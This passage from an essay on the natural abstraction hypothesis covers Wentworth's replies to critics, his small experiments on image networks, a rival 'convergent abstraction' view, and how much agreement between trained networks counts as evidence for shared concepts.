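Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally in space and time. For digits that arrive one after another, this favours S, since a and b come before c and the total. The division that favours T groups the first digit with the final total, apart from what came between them. For digits that arrive all at once, locality doesn't help. One of the critics also doubted that locality settles the question for physical systems, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable but mixes variables from distant places.

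*An Ontology of Representations* extends this objection to the standard example, temperature. It argues that temperature can't simply be read off from the molecules, because deriving thermodynamics from their motion involves choices about which details to ignore.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also noted that many of the results concerned infinite distances, and that no theorem showed that a learner under selection pressure would end up with natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed with much of this, and conceded that he had been overexcited when he called one claim basically proven. The 2025 theorem deals with approximation far better than the earlier ones, but there is still no proof that training leads to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect that it does, and say that the question wasn't their paper's main focus.

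### Wentworth's experiments

The critics worried that Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical but had run no major experiments on it. In the first of his small experiments, he used a network that classifies handwritten digits and looked at small changes to the data that would shift its trained weights in the directions that most affected its performance. A few images that the network misclassified, or only just got right, dominated all the effects, and the phenomenon he was looking for did not matter much.

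He then studied networks that generate images from a short list of numbers. For a given image, he calculated how small changes to those numbers would alter the picture. This shows the directions in which a network can easily vary the image. He found settings at which two networks trained on the same data produced nearly the same image. The directions in which they could easily vary it were roughly the same.

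Wentworth also tested a rough version of the redundancy idea within an image. Non-adjacent patches should depend strongly on the same few input directions and otherwise vary independently, and he basically found this. He described all this as rough heuristic testing, not a test of predictions carefully derived from the theory. He also said it revealed little about the networks' internals. Two networks that have learned to produce the same range of images should agree on how those images can vary, whatever happens inside them.

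In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside an image generator. They hoped its edits would match human concepts better than those of existing tools. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth reports that the editor did not work very well, that they learned little from it, and that they now consider the project a major mistake. He adds in a comment that it succeeded about as well as his earlier experiment on a small network, but the standard was higher because they now wanted to move one person's head, whereas before it had been enough to move anything in a natural way.

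The failure isn't strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. By design, the experiment used the easiest and crudest approach at every step. It also used only one generator, so it didn't test whether networks agree.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a project much closer to a test for shared abstractions. A researcher would train networks with several architectures on several datasets about physical systems, work out how each network represents those systems, and check whether the representations converge. Wentworth calls this approach "mind-first" and considers it much less developed than starting from physics.

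Wentworth wants researchers to use images or video for this, because text consists of symbols that people have already abstracted from the world. In the comments on the 2024 update, one interpretability researcher replied that internet text is also closely tied to the structure of the universe, so findings about how networks learn should mostly carry over. That may be right for general facts about learning, but Wentworth's objection is stronger for testing whether an abstraction comes from the world. It applies to nearly all the experiments on language models, and to small networks that learned arithmetic or permutations from symbols.

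### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, offers a more modest explanation for agreement between learners. It compares learning to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But this body shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look very different.

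According to the essay, learners likewise converge on the same abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they know. This agreement can be real and useful but still break when the architecture, the training or the strength of optimisation changes. Natural latents would be one of several sources of convergence.

The main example is image classification. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about what is an apple, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence. So the classifier's concept overlaps with ours on ordinary photographs but differs from it on other images. Fort and others trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense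 to people. For example, the change that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. Human-like concepts emerged from ordinary images, but only with a suitable constraint on the learner.

The essay's greatest worry is about moral concepts. Some people hope that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have found a natural abstraction of goodness. If the models' concept of goodness is only convergent, it may agree with ours in most cases and still fail when a powerful system optimises for it.

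Several readers objected that the distinction was unclear. One argued that the pressures to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently are close to universal, so abstractions that converge under them are natural in the sense that matters. This reader would give up the stronger claim only if agreement required additional shared pressures. The reader expected even learners with different senses to converge on many of the same abstractions, but guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another reader pointed out that the evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

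Others argued about whether similarity is objective. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not form one when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Two learners could therefore form the same clusters merely because they measure similarity in the same way. The reply was that natural abstraction research uses information theory to avoid depending on such choices. This works when each part is redescribed reversibly on its own, which leaves the information the parts share unchanged, but not when the new description mixes the parts, as in the example of the two particles.

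The hypotheses are still different, although the point about wings is a good one. Physics explains why wings work but not why squid lack a spine. The hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter changes the learner and leaves the world alone. The more changes of design, training method and kind of input an abstraction survives, the less its dependence on the learner matters. If it disappears with the first change, calling it natural is misleading. In practice the difference is one of degree, and experiments can measure it.

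### How much agreement is worth

Some invented probabilities show why the choice of networks matters so much. Let the natural hypothesis be that the world favours one summary so strongly that most learners arrive at it. Let the contingent hypothesis be that learners arrive at it only with particular designs and training. Suppose we start by considering them equally likely. After two networks agree, the probability of the natural hypothesis is

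$$P(\text{natural}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{natural})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{natural})+P(\text{agree}\mid\text{contingent})}.$$

All the numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

| How the two networks differ | Chance of agreement if natural | Chance of agreement if contingent | Natural, after agreement | Natural, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
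| Design, but not data | 0.85 | 0.60 | 59% | 27% |
| Design and data | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Design and data, on a task with two equally good summaries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Agreement between networks that differ only in random seed barely changes the probability of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the rival hypothesis predicts it too. Ten such agreements would raise the probability only to 63% even if they were independent evidence, and they aren't, because a design that causes one pair of seeds to agree will tend to cause other pairs to agree. One agreement between networks that differ in design and data is stronger evidence than all ten.

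A weak test makes even the best comparison less informative. Suppose a test reports agreement in 30% of the cases where the networks differ. In the third row, the chances of a reported agreement then become 0.86 and 0.44, and a report of agreement raises the probability to 66% instead of 80%.

The table's "different data" category is also very broad. Two language models trained on different collections of web text are probably closer to the second row than to the third. A network trained on video and one trained on sonar recordings would be a good example of the third, if there were a task both could do.

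Disagreement between seeds has a larger effect than agreement because it is more surprising under either hypothesis. Almost half of the hundred permutation networks departed from the explanation that fitted the rest. Whether this is a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on whether the task belongs in the last row.

### What disagreement could refute

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives no reason to expect learners to choose the same summary when several are equally good, as with S and T in the adding task, the irreps that permutation networks use, and Clocks and Pizzas. Agreement or disagreement on these tasks is therefore little evidence for or against the hypothesis, which is about how the physical world can be summarised. Disagreement does count against strong universality, which is a claim about networks.

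Which abstractions a learner uses also depends on its experience. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of someone who has never seen snow and so has no concept of it, but would learn the concept from very few examples. In their careful wording, the hypothesis is that most learners use subsets of the same limited set of abstractions, so two networks could both satisfy it without having any abstraction in common.

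The natural abstraction hypothesis risks becoming unfalsifiable. One participant in the LessWrong debate complained that its defenders immediately agreed with him that many systems don't converge, but didn't treat this as evidence against it. If defenders can add a new abstraction to the set of natural ones whenever networks disagree, the claim that learners draw from a common set is empty. The claim is testable only if the set is small and is written down before anyone looks at the networks.

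Representation theory supplies such a list for permutations, and the networks' neurons did specialise in irreps from it. The networks were more alike in the parts available to them than in how they combined those parts. This would partly support the hypothesis if the task were about the physical world.

For some physical systems, the theory of natural latents can predict what networks will represent before anyone trains one. For a gas in equilibrium, it predicts temperature. Suppose networks of several designs learn to predict the state of one chunk of gas from another. If their predictions are nearly perfect and all the information passes through a narrow layer, that layer must contain temperature to a good approximation. Finding temperature there with a probe would therefore be unsurprising, and failing to find it would suggest a mistake in the measurement or in the theorem's assumptions.

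Interchange interventions could produce a more damaging result. An experimenter might replace the temperature in each network with its value from another run and find that the predictions change correctly in one design but not in the others, even after trying a range of reasonably simple maps. The networks would then all contain the same information about the gas without sharing a usable variable for it. That would not contradict the theorem, but it would undermine the hope that people can recognise an AI system's concepts and refer to them.
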